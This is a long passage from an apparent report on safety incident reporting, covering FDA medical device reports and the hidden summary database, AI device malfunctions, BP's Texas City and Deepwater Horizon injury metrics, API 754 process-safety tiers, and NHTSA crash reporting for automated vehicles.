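The evidence that reports change practice comes mostly from individual cases, but the 2012 inspector general's study provides one of the few counts. Staff had reported 40 of the harmful events in the sample, and hospitals investigated 28 of these and changed their policies after five, according to Care and Cost's *Tracking Adverse Events* (2012). The reported events were only 14% of the total, so fewer than 2% of all the harmful events led to a policy change through reporting.

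A national database can reveal rare hazards that a single hospital would miss. Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Patient safety's missing link* that healthcare has concentrated on reporting at the expense of responding, but that very large collections of reports are uniquely placed to draw attention to some risks. If a mistake happens once every ten years at each of England's 205 trusts, no single trust will see a pattern. Nationally, it happens about 20 times a year. Even if staff report only 17% of cases, reviewers will receive three or four reports a year, which can be enough if somebody recognises that they describe the same problem.

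In December 2008, for example, the National Patient Safety Agency used NRLS reports to warn hospitals about overdoses of the sedative midazolam. Some ampoules contained much more than most patients needed for a minor procedure, and staff sometimes injected the whole ampoule. The agency told hospitals to restrict the strong ampoules to areas such as intensive care and to stock a weaker solution elsewhere.

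This was a much easier problem than falls, which have many causes and happen on every ward. The reports described one recognisable mistake, and a pharmacist could change what was in the cupboard to make it less likely. Nurses and doctors did not have to remember a new rule in the middle of a procedure, and an inspector could see at a glance whether the ward had complied. A national body had the authority to send the same instruction to every hospital. Most incident reports meet few of these conditions, so a local investigator has to work out what to change and then persuade colleagues to do it.

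Researchers have only recently begun to test whether hospitals can make that second kind of report more useful. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025) describes the first trial of a scheme that ties reports from nurses and other staff to feedback and action. Such schemes should be judged by whether patients suffer less harm. Researchers would have to measure that harm from patients' notes, because a successful scheme could easily increase the number of reports.

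Hospitals cannot remove some hazards themselves. If an infusion pump has a confusing keypad, a ward can warn its staff or buy a different pump, but only the manufacturer, which has its own reporting duties, can redesign the keypad.

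## Medical device reports, late filings and hidden categories

If an infusion pump may have contributed to a patient's death in an American hospital, the hospital must tell the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. If the pump may have caused a serious injury, the hospital normally has to tell only the manufacturer. If the pump fails without hurting anyone, the hospital does not have to report the failure. The manufacturer must report all three kinds of event to the FDA, so most of what the regulator learns about a device comes from the company that sells it.

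The FDA first imposed these duties on manufacturers and importers in 1984. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005), Congress extended them to hospitals in 1990 to get more complete reports. The hospital deadline in the table comes from MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 days, or five working days if urgent |
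| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | No duty | 10 working days |

The five-day deadline applies when the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, or when the FDA has asked for such reports in writing, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Doctors and patients may also report to the FDA voluntarily.

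American law requires device makers to report any malfunction that would probably cause harm if it happened again. They must therefore report near misses, which most other industries collect through voluntary schemes. Filing a report does not count as an admission that the device was at fault.

### The public database and its limits

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The filer describes the event in words, chooses codes for what went wrong with the device and the patient, and classifies the event as a death, a serious injury, a malfunction or "other". Before publishing a report, the FDA removes the names of the person and hospital that reported the event. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new platform covering drugs, vaccines and food as well as devices would replace MAUDE.

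FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists about 53,000 device records for 2000 and 2.9 million for 2025. But FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use the reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. The data have the usual problems of under-reporting and a missing denominator, and nobody has verified that the device caused the harm. If a hospital, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, it appears in the data three times.

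People use MAUDE to compare devices anyway, because they have little other information. Hospital engineers consult it when they investigate injuries and decide what to buy. Sales representatives can print out a competitor's public reports and show them to a surgeon.

### The staplers that seemed to work

Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue at the same time, locked up. He searched MAUDE for similar failures and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. He published an article about the problem in 2013.

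The FDA kept many reports of medical device incidents in a separate database that the public could not see. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a KFF Health News investigation published in March 2019, found that at least 1.1 million incidents had been reported there since 2016. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told the reporters he had never heard of the programme, and neither had the device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on equipment safety.

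The programme, called alternative summary reporting, began in 1997. After scandals over under-reporting, Congress had allowed criminal penalties for device companies, and thousands of reports a month began to arrive. The FDA had about 15 people to read them. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped set up the programme, called the work "mind-numbing" because so many reports were nearly identical. The FDA's *Summary Reporting Approval For Adverse Events* (1997) argued that the agency already knew these events well and could monitor them from periodic summaries, with less work for itself and the industry. *Some Manufacturers to Replace MDRs with Summary Reports* (1997), in the trade magazine MD+DI, predicted that the change would remove up to 27,000 individual reports a year.

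A company with an exemption sent the FDA a spreadsheet every quarter. Under the rules in FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2000), each event got one line with the model, the date, the event type and a few codes, but no description of what had happened. The company still had to investigate every complaint, and the FDA could demand a full report on any of them. The exemption did not cover fires, explosions, unusual events, urgent hazards or the newest high-risk devices. It also did not cover deaths, except some involving mechanical heart valves that had been in place for at least five years.

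This was a sensible way to look for a sudden rise in a familiar fault, but a surgeon might not know about an event that was well known to the FDA. Kwazneski could have learned from a published total, without 10,000 individual descriptions, that staplers jammed often enough for him to need a plan for it.

### How many stapler reports were hidden

In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. This comparison became the best-known fact about the programme, but it somewhat exaggerates how much was missing from the public database. Companies also filed public reports under "staples", a separate device category, and experts told reporters that the two names often described the same problem.

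KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* reports that more than 56,000 malfunctions went to the hidden database from 2011 to 2018, out of nearly 110,000 reports in all. That is about half, and a surgeon who searched only for "stapler" would have missed most of the other half too. ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers* breaks down the total into 412 deaths, 11,181 serious injuries and 98,404 malfunctions.

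Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used the exemption until July 2017. It publicly reported about 1,000 staple injuries and malfunctions in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. Much or all of this alarming rise in the public count may have come from the end of the exemption.

The hidden database only partly explains why the FDA was slow to act on staplers, because the agency could read both databases. In 2004 an FDA researcher, Lori Brown, had published an article calling the number of stapler deaths a "reason for concern". By March 2018 the FDA had individual reports of 366 deaths involving staplers or staples since 2011. Yet staplers were still in its lowest risk class, alongside tongue depressors, so manufacturers could sell a new model without first submitting it for review.

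### What the FDA did in 2019

The FDA withdrew the staplers' exemption in February 2019, a month before the investigation appeared but several months after the reporters had begun asking for records. Scott Gottlieb, then the commissioner, told KFF Health News after publication that he had no immediate plans to release the hidden data. In May an advisory panel recommended moving staplers to a higher risk class, a change that Medtronic supported, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA later made the change. In June the agency ended the whole programme and published the programme's data.

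The FDA says it did not publish the reports earlier because their format was incompatible with MAUDE. That is a weak excuse for two decades of secrecy, since in 2019 the agency posted the files on its website instead. It had made one improvement in 2017, when it began requiring companies to file a public companion report giving the number of events in each summary.

KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents in the released files. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million and dental implants for 2.1 million, together nearly four-fifths of the total. Common problems with the meters included losing power and arriving damaged. These figures partly support the FDA's original argument, because few people would learn much from two million accounts of faulty meters. But the files also included nearly half a million incidents with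 breast implants and 66,000 with staplers.

The files also recorded 176 deaths, 59 of which did not qualify for the exemption. FDA staff were supposed to query such entries, but the reporters found that companies had apparently corrected only eight of the 59 in later summaries. Outsiders had difficulty checking the effects on patients in the other entries because the FDA did not release the codes describing those effects until February 2022.

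Summary reporting continues in a narrower form. Since 2018, makers of eligible devices have been able to report malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in quarterly batches. Shuren, in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, says this lets staff concentrate on the most serious risks. By 2019, more than 5,600 types of device, 87% of the total, were eligible. FDA (2024) considers the summaries as effective as individual reports for finding malfunctions in these devices. The summaries are public and describe the events, which corrects the worst fault of the old programme. But MAUDE lists a batch of 156 malfunctions as one report and records the number in a separate field, so anyone who counts reports without checking that field will undercount malfunctions.

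Other exemptions could hide far more serious events. The FDA let makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, combine injuries alleged in lawsuits into single reports, and one "injury" report covered 1,175 patients. Heart valve maker Edwards Lifesciences filed more than 1,800 deaths as summaries from a patient registry, a list that doctors keep of everyone who receives the valve. Edwards argued that this avoided counting a death twice when the company also learned of it from another source. Some registry exemptions remain, and the FDA now publishes what it can release from them through MAUDE.

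### Deaths filed as something else

Even an individual public report can be hard to find if the company files it in the wrong category. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) searched MAUDE for reports that described a patient's death in the text but did not list death as the event type. They used a language-processing program to look for phrases such as "patient expired" in reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020.

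The program picked out 290,141 reports. Reporters had classified 151,145 of them as deaths, leaving about 139,000 classified as something else or not at all. The researchers read a random 1,000 of these and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. That suggests about 31,552 of the 139,000 reports involved a death. Adding the reports classified as deaths gives about 182,700, so roughly 17% of reports involving a death were not classified as deaths.

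The category affects who reads the report. According to Lalani and colleagues, the FDA routinely reviews every report classified as a death but not every injury or malfunction. An FDA spokesperson, however, told MedTech Dive that the agency reviews every report. About 150,000 reports arrived each month in 2021, so it is unlikely that a clinician studied each one closely, though the FDA may count a quicker check as a review.

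The FDA also objected that a report mentioning a death is not necessarily misclassified. A reporter should choose "death" only if the device caused or contributed to the death, or may have done so. In one case from the hidden database, Medtronic said that a patient with a faulty insulin pump had died of a stroke and pneumonia, not from the malfunction. If that is right, "malfunction" was the correct category. Madris Kinard, who co-authored the study and whose company developed the search software, accepts that a mislabelled report does not always mean the device was unsafe.

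So the 17% probably includes some deaths that had nothing to do with the device, but the search would also have missed deaths described in words not on its list. Lalani and colleagues note that the rules also require a death report when the cause of death is unknown, which should leave companies less room to guess in their own favor. But manufacturers file over 95% of reports, and they usually make the first judgement about whether their own product may have killed someone.

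### Late reports from a few companies

A 2025 study in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, measured manufacturers' reporting times by comparing the date each company said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received its report. The study covered 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

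| Time from the company's awareness to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

According to the journal's press release, over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but this figure includes all those with missing or invalid dates. The study found that about 600,000 were late, two-thirds of them by more than six months. About 7% of death reports (1,004) were late, compared with 14% of malfunction reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk devices were late, against 6.9% for the lowest-risk ones.

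Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, and 13 devices for 50.4%, according to Medical Device Network. The FDA could therefore considerably reduce late reports by dealing with a few companies. But other manufacturers also filed late, and the average rate of late reporting across manufacturers was 23.4%.

BD, a maker of infusion pumps, was among the companies with the most late reports. It told MedTech Dive that the reports came from a review of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, and that it had not been withholding customers' complaints. If so, many of the late reports exist because someone went looking for them. A regulator that punished all lateness equally would discourage such reviews, so Kaplow and Shavell's argument for lighter penalties for people who come forward applies here too.

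The researchers recommended warning letters, follow-up enforcement and perhaps a public list of companies and devices with many late reports. They also want the FDA to require companies to state when they learned of an event. This would fill in the missing dates, but the FDA would still rely on companies to report them accurately. The study also could not include reports that companies never sent, so a manufacturer that reported half its incidents on time and concealed the rest would appear to have no late reports.

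### Complaints that stayed at Philips

In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million ventilators and sleep apnoea machines because the foam used to reduce their noise was breaking down. Reporters at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that Philips had received thousands of reports of problems before it told the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

People had noticed problems and told the manufacturer. A hospital that told Philips about a serious injury would normally have done all that the law required, even if Philips then did nothing with the report. Philips could see how many complaints there were, which no single hospital could, but reporting the pattern might force it to recall millions of machines, which would cost far more than filing the reports.

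Philips has so far faced only modest public penalties. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, a critical commentary from an American think tank, says that a federal court ordered the company to make safety improvements, but that neither Philips nor its employees had been fined or jailed. It also cites a December 2025 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which found that the FDA had ordered only four device recalls since 1990. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, so a company that withholds complaints can also delay a recall.

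Other companies besides Philips also collected complaints for years. Between 2002 and 2013, 32,000 women reported problems with the permanent birth control implant Essure to its manufacturer, while the FDA received 1,023 reports. Some of the complaints may not have met the reporting threshold, but the gap is wide even compared with those in hospital reporting. According to KFF Health News (2024), Medtronic received tens of thousands of complaints about a damaged ring on its insulin pumps before it acted and warned patients.

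Lalani and colleagues suggest that doctors, hospitals and patients should report directly to the FDA, whether or not they also tell the manufacturer. The regulator could then have learned about the foam without relying on Philips. Direct reporting would also bring in more duplicates, and the FDA already has more reports than it can easily read.

### What MAUDE records about AI

The database contains very few reports about stand-alone medical software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 from 2015 to 2019, out of 5.1 million reports for all devices, or about one in 24,000. The count leaves out software built into machines such as pumps, and many of the stand-alone products may have had few users.

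Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports about devices that use AI or machine learning. They found that 91% were classified as malfunctions and only two, or 0.21%, as deaths, which implies a total of roughly 950 reports. Both deaths involved users of the same blood glucose monitor, and according to the reports themselves, neither was related to the device. Lalani and colleagues had found the opposite problem, with deaths classified under other categories.

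Babic and colleagues conclude that the three main event types often do not match what the reports describe. The categories work reasonably well for a pump with a cracked ring, because a technician can compare the ring with the design and see that it has failed. But an AI system that gives a wrong prediction may be working as its manufacturer promised, because nobody promised that it would always be right. StarFish Medical, a device developer, points out that this kind of fault may become visible only after someone combines many cases.

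Suppose a program that reads scans is meant to detect 85% of cancers, so it should miss about 150 among 1,000 patients with cancer. At hospitals with a different type of scanner, it detects only 75% and misses 250 of every 1,000. The extra 100 missed cancers are a serious failure, but each looks like the 150 that doctors should expect. A radiologist who finds one cannot know whether to call it a malfunction.

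One hospital may not see enough patients to tell either. Among 20 people with cancer, a program that detects 85% of cancers would miss three on average, and one that detects 75% would miss five. But the better program would still miss five or more about one time in six by chance. Among 1,000 people with cancer, it would almost never miss 250 or more.

A missed diagnosis by software is also harder to notice than a jammed stapler, which the surgeon sees at once. If a program wrongly clears a scan, the patient may go home and learn about the cancer a year later at another hospital, where nobody connects it with the software.

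To find the drop from 85% to 75%, someone would have to follow patients whose scans the program had read, identify those who turned out to have cancer, and calculate how many the program had missed on each type of scanner. Since 2012, the FDA has been working on a national system that would search routine health data for device problems, and Shuren called this kind of active surveillance the future of device safety. The system could supply the denominator that MAUDE lacks, but for AI it would also need to record which program read each scan and its result.

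## Injury counts as false comfort at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon

A company can count its injuries accurately and still learn very little about whether its plant will explode. BP's refinery at Texas City, the third largest in the United States, had a very low injury rate in early 2005. On 17 March its manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". Six days later an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

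The fullest account of the Texas City explosion is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and, like the NTSB in aviation, cannot fine anyone. Operators were restarting part of the refinery after maintenance, and they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and the liquid shot out of the top of an old vent stack, forming a vapour cloud. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the cloud.

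All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the stack. They had just returned from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012).

### What BP measured

BP had other figures about Texas City, and most of them were getting worse.

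| Measure | Before the explosion |
|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in a July 2004 presentation |
| Leaks and other escapes of material | Up from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Process safety tasks completed | Down from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 |
| Deaths | Three in 2004 |

The three deaths did not raise the injury rate, because the official formula counted injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers and left out fatalities. In 2003 and 2004 this rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme. It determined 10% of the bonus, while cost measures determined 50%.

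BP's senior refining executives considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because an improved injury rate had falsely reassured them.

At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) concluded that relying on injury rates had created "a false sense of confidence". The panel accepted that BP had significantly reduced injuries, but it found serious weaknesses at all five refineries. It also noted that other companies used injury rates in the same way.

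The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that regulates workplace safety, also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its planned inspections on sites with high rates, so a refinery with few injuries and many leaks was less likely to get a thorough inspection.

### Slips and explosions

The Baker panel's main distinction is between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours.

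Many managers had learned to picture accidents as a pyramid, with serious ones at the top and minor ones at the base, an idea that goes back to the insurance researcher Herbert Heinrich in 1931. On this view, reducing minor accidents should also reduce serious ones. This is reasonable for accidents of the same kind, since fewer stumbles on a staircase should mean fewer broken hips. But preventing an explosion depends on inspections, alarms, working gauges and valves, and engineers who understand the plant. A company can neglect all of these while its workers hold the handrail and wear safety glasses.

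Counting explosions instead would not help much, because, like fatal airline crashes, they are too rare. Suppose a well-kept refinery has a major explosion once every 30 years on average, and its owner then cuts maintenance so that it has one every ten years. The refinery is now three times as dangerous, but it will probably still go five years without an explosion, since the chance of that has fallen only from about 85% to about 61%. If a campaign against slips meanwhile halves minor injuries from 100 a year to 50, the injury total will look much better.

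Other sites besides Texas City had good injury records before a disaster. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists several, including the Tesoro refinery at Anacortes, Washington. An explosion there killed seven workers in April 2010, a few weeks after the refinery had won a national safety award based on injury rates.

These cases show that a disaster can happen at a site with a low injury rate, but not that a low rate makes one more likely. The Board chose sites that had already had serious accidents, and plenty of refineries with few injuries have never exploded. A proper test would compare leaks and fires at sites with high and low injury rates. Regulators can decide where to send inspectors without waiting for that test, by looking at the leaks themselves.

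### The near misses nobody reported

The tower that overflowed at Texas City had come close to overflowing before. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look in the refinery's computer records, where they could have found it, much as the FAA could have found the close encounters at Washington in its radar data.

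The vent system had also released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. Three did not appear in any BP database. BP recorded the other five as environmental releases, and it investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. Engineers responsible for preventing fires may never see a leak that is recorded as an environmental release.

The refinery's manager introduced a "Just Culture" policy together with faster punishment, to create what he called a "culture of discipline". A business plan from March 2005 then listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as one of the refinery's main safety risks. This does not prove that the policy caused the fear, but staff are unlikely to admit mistakes under a policy they know mainly for its punishments.

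Staff who did report problems often saw little result. By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the actions its process safety investigations had called for. In a survey that winter, workers said managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents.

### The visitors on the Deepwater Horizon

Five years later BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned and run by the contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010, executives from both companies were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. That evening oil and gas escaped from the well and exploded, killing 11 people and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

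The crew had been sealing the well so that the rig could leave. They had to run a pressure test to check that the cement at the bottom was holding, but they had no written procedure for the test or written criteria for passing it. They misread the result and reacted too late when oil and gas began to flow.

A little over a month earlier, the same rig's crew had been slow to respond to a kick, an unexpected flow of oil or gas into the well that can precede a blowout. BP investigated and discussed the findings informally with Transocean, which apparently changed nothing. In December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig had also reacted late to a flow in the North Sea, but the emergency valves on the seabed sealed the well. Transocean wrote up the lessons but did not share them effectively with crews elsewhere, much as the warning from Davis-Besse did not reach the people who needed it before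 Three Mile Island.

An injury count would have included neither event, because neither injured anyone. BP's performance report for the Gulf in 2009 included leaks and spills but not kicks. Its lines for overdue inspections and for assessments of major accident risks were blank.

Transocean required everyone on board to submit a card every day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. Crew members told investigators that the daily quota produced pointless cards, and that meetings focused on the number of cards instead of their content. Some had seen colleagues fired over a bad card. The safest way for a worker to fill such a quota is to write about something like missing safety glasses. The cards mostly recorded things of that kind rather than problems like a failing cement seal, which very few people on a rig can see.

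Transocean's president, Steven Newman, had noticed part of the problem. In September 2009 he wrote to senior managers that the company's supposed early warnings were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents, but Transocean was still using them seven months later.

### A bonus for the year of the disaster

Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history". When the US securities regulator asked it to explain, Transocean (2011) described in a letter how it had reached that conclusion.

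Safety determined a quarter of each executive's annual bonus. Half of the safety score came from the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, and half from a measure of how severe each incident could have been. In 2010, the year of the worst accident in the company's history, the injury rate was 0.74, against a target of 0.73, and the severity measure beat its target. Together they produced a safety payout of 115% of the target amount. Because of the deaths, the board's pay committee set the injury half to zero, which reduced the payout to 67.4%, all of it from the measure of potential severity.

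Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, objected that the statistics ignored the 11 deaths. The injury rate did include deaths, but each counted as one case, the same as a cut that needed stitches. If a company's staff work 40 million hours a year, a rate of 0.73 means 146 recordable cases. Nine deaths, the number of Transocean employees who died on the rig, would add only 0.045 to the rate.

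The formula also rewarded small reductions in the injury rate generously. If the rate was 10% below the target, the payout for that half of the score rose from 100% to 150%. In the same imaginary company, managers could achieve this by preventing about 15 injuries, or by persuading about 15 injured workers to accept first aid, which did not count, instead of seeing a doctor. For Newman, whose target bonus equalled his $900,000 salary, the increase would have been worth about $56,000. The formula had this weakness whether or not anyone at Transocean took advantage of it.

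Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) reported that Newman's bonuses for 2010 totaled $374,062. SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim's Families* (2011) reported that the executives gave their safety bonuses, about $250,000 in all, to a fund for the victims' families after public anger. The securities regulator had asked why the pay committee withheld bonuses over deaths in 2008 and 2009 but paid them for 2010.

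### How many injuries go unreported

Even as a measure of personal safety, an injury count depends on workers reporting their injuries. Probst and Estrada (2010), in *Accident under-reporting among employees*, surveyed 425 workers in five industries with above-average injury risks. The workers described about two and a half unreported accidents for every one they had reported to their employers, which means they had reported about 29%. These figures rely on memory, and workers may remember unreported accidents differently from reported ones. But under-reporting was worse where workers thought their employer cared less about safety or where supervisors enforced the rules inconsistently, so a poorly run workplace can have a misleadingly low injury count.

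A bonus tied to the injury count gives workers another reason not to report injuries. If a whole team loses its bonus when one member reports a cut hand, the injured worker has to consider her colleagues' money as well as her own. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the bonus raises the cost of reporting, and a hidden cut is unlikely to be discovered.

There is less direct evidence on bonuses than this argument suggests. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about a quarter of American manufacturers had safety incentive programmes, most of which rewarded low injury rates. It found little research on whether such programmes suppress injury reports, although several experts told it that they probably do. Companies that pay for low injury counts may also treat injured workers differently from other companies, which would make the effect of the payment hard to isolate.

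Texas City offers limited evidence that people respond to what a bonus measures. Until 2003, the refinery's bonus formula included the completion of process safety tasks. The manager responsible for process safety said that the completion rate had fallen since BP removed that measure. This is only one refinery, and its budget was shrinking, but the example suggests that companies should pay for work that prevents explosions. They should also check the quality of that work, since Transocean's daily cards show the problem with rewarding quantity alone.

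### Sorting leaks into tiers

In 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to improve its incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators. It also asked the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a common standard for process safety indicators. The standard, API 754, appeared in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. It applied to refineries and chemical plants, so it would not have covered the rig.

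API 754 sorts events into four tiers. The table uses a single pump as an example.

| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the gravest consequences, or very large ones | The pump leaks and the fire kills someone |
| 2 | Smaller releases | The pump leaks a moderate amount and nobody is hurt |
| 3 | Demands on a safety system | Pressure rises too far and an automatic shutdown stops the pump |
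| 4 | The condition of equipment and management | The pump's inspection is overdue |

Suppose the pump's seal fails outdoors and 400 kilograms of flammable liquid escape within an hour. The first step is to check the consequences. Nobody is hurt, no neighbours have to shelter and nothing catches fire, so the consequences do not put the leak in Tier 1. The second is to compare the amount with the thresholds for that liquid. If Tier 1 starts at 1,000 kilograms in an hour and Tier 2 at 100, which is about right for gasoline, this is a Tier 2 event. If the same 400 kilograms had leaked evenly over eight hours, only 50 would have escaped in any one hour, and the leak would fall below both thresholds. The injury rate would be zero in either case.

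The company usually estimates the amount, so it has some room to manipulate figures near a threshold. Tier 1 and 2 events have common definitions, so a regulator can compare companies, but at a single plant they may be too rare to show a trend. Tier 3 and 4 events, which would include the repeated overfilling at Texas City, are frequent enough to warn of trouble. But each company defines its own, so a low number may only reflect a narrow definition. Rafael Moure-Eraso, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, called the standard a step forward in 2012 but wanted more emphasis on such early warnings. American nuclear analysts avoid some of these difficulties by estimating how likely each event was to end in disaster.

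It is hard to tell whether the standard has prevented explosions, for the same reason that a clean five-year record proves little. It has at least changed what the industry rewards, since the trade association whose award Tesoro won now considers API 754 data as well as injuries. But better measures have not been enough everywhere. In 2022, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caused a fatal fire at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, which the Baker panel had criticised for a lack of trust between managers and workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects that fire with the lessons of Texas City.

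### Surveys, confidential reports and an eight-hour deadline

Norway's offshore regulator uses several measures in RNNP, the annual study of risk on the country's oil and gas installations that it has published since about 2000. It counts events that could lead to a disaster, such as gas leaks, kicks and ships on a collision course, and weights them by how many people they could kill. It also includes the results of tests on safety equipment and, every second year, a survey of offshore workers. If reported leaks fall while more workers say that colleagues hide incidents, the regulator has a reason to doubt the fall.

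The number of larger gas leaks roughly halved in the first years of the study, after Norwegian companies set themselves a target. A target for leaks can also encourage concealment, but a large leak is harder to hide than a sprained wrist because it sets off gas detectors and may shut down a platform. The companies were also replacing equipment and changing procedures, so the drop cannot all be credited to the study. But the study let them see whether those efforts were working, which an injury rate could not have done.

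The United States set up SafeOCS, a confidential reporting scheme for offshore work, after the Macondo disaster. As with aviation's ASRS, reports go to a neutral body, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The law forbids the bureau to give identifiable reports to the offshore regulator. Companies must report certain equipment failures, but reporting near misses is voluntary. Crews in the Gulf of Mexico could have learned through a scheme like this what happened to the North Sea crew, without that crew being named, if Transocean had chosen to report it.

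The Chemical Safety Board's more basic difficulty was finding out about accidents at all. Congress told it in 1990 to create a reporting rule, but the Board issued one only in 2020, after a court order. The rule gave companies eight hours to report an accidental release that caused a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage. Under such a rule, BP would have had to report a burst pipe and fire at Texas City in March 2004, which did $30 million of damage a year before the explosion. It would not have had to report the times the tower overfilled during start-up before 23 March 2005, because they caused no injuries or damage.

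## Crash reports from automated vehicles

The American rules on automated driving, like the Chemical Safety Board's, leave out near misses. A robotaxi's operator must report a collision with a pedestrian to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, but does not have to tell the federal government if the vehicle runs a red light and hits nothing. NHTSA introduced the reporting requirement in June 2021 through its Standing General Order, which it sent to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*.

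The order covers both driver assistance and automated driving. A driver-assistance system (Level 2 on the industry's scale) can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, as sold to car owners, are Level 2 systems. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

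### Which crashes companies must report

The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash on a public road if the system was on and the crash did any of the following:

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital;
- involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car;
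- set off an air bag;
- left a vehicle needing a tow, but only if the company's car had an automated driving system.

Companies must also report less serious crashes of cars with automated driving systems if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or crashed on its own. They don't have to report a crash in which a human driver bumps a waiting robotaxi and does $500 of damage. Reports are due by the middle of the following month.

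The system counts as on if it was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without this look-back period, the data would leave out a system that handed control to the driver one second before impact. The rule also covers crashes that the system had nothing to do with, so a report does not mean that the automation was at fault.

The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, even if it has not yet verified the information. Notice can come from the car's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

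### What the amendments changed

| Version | In force from | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First amendment | August 2021 | Serious crashes due within one day, with an update after ten; online reporting portal opens |
| Second amendment | May 2023 | Adds a five-day report for some crashes |
| Third amendment | June 2025 | Five days for all serious crashes; no fixed ten-day update; fewer crashes count |

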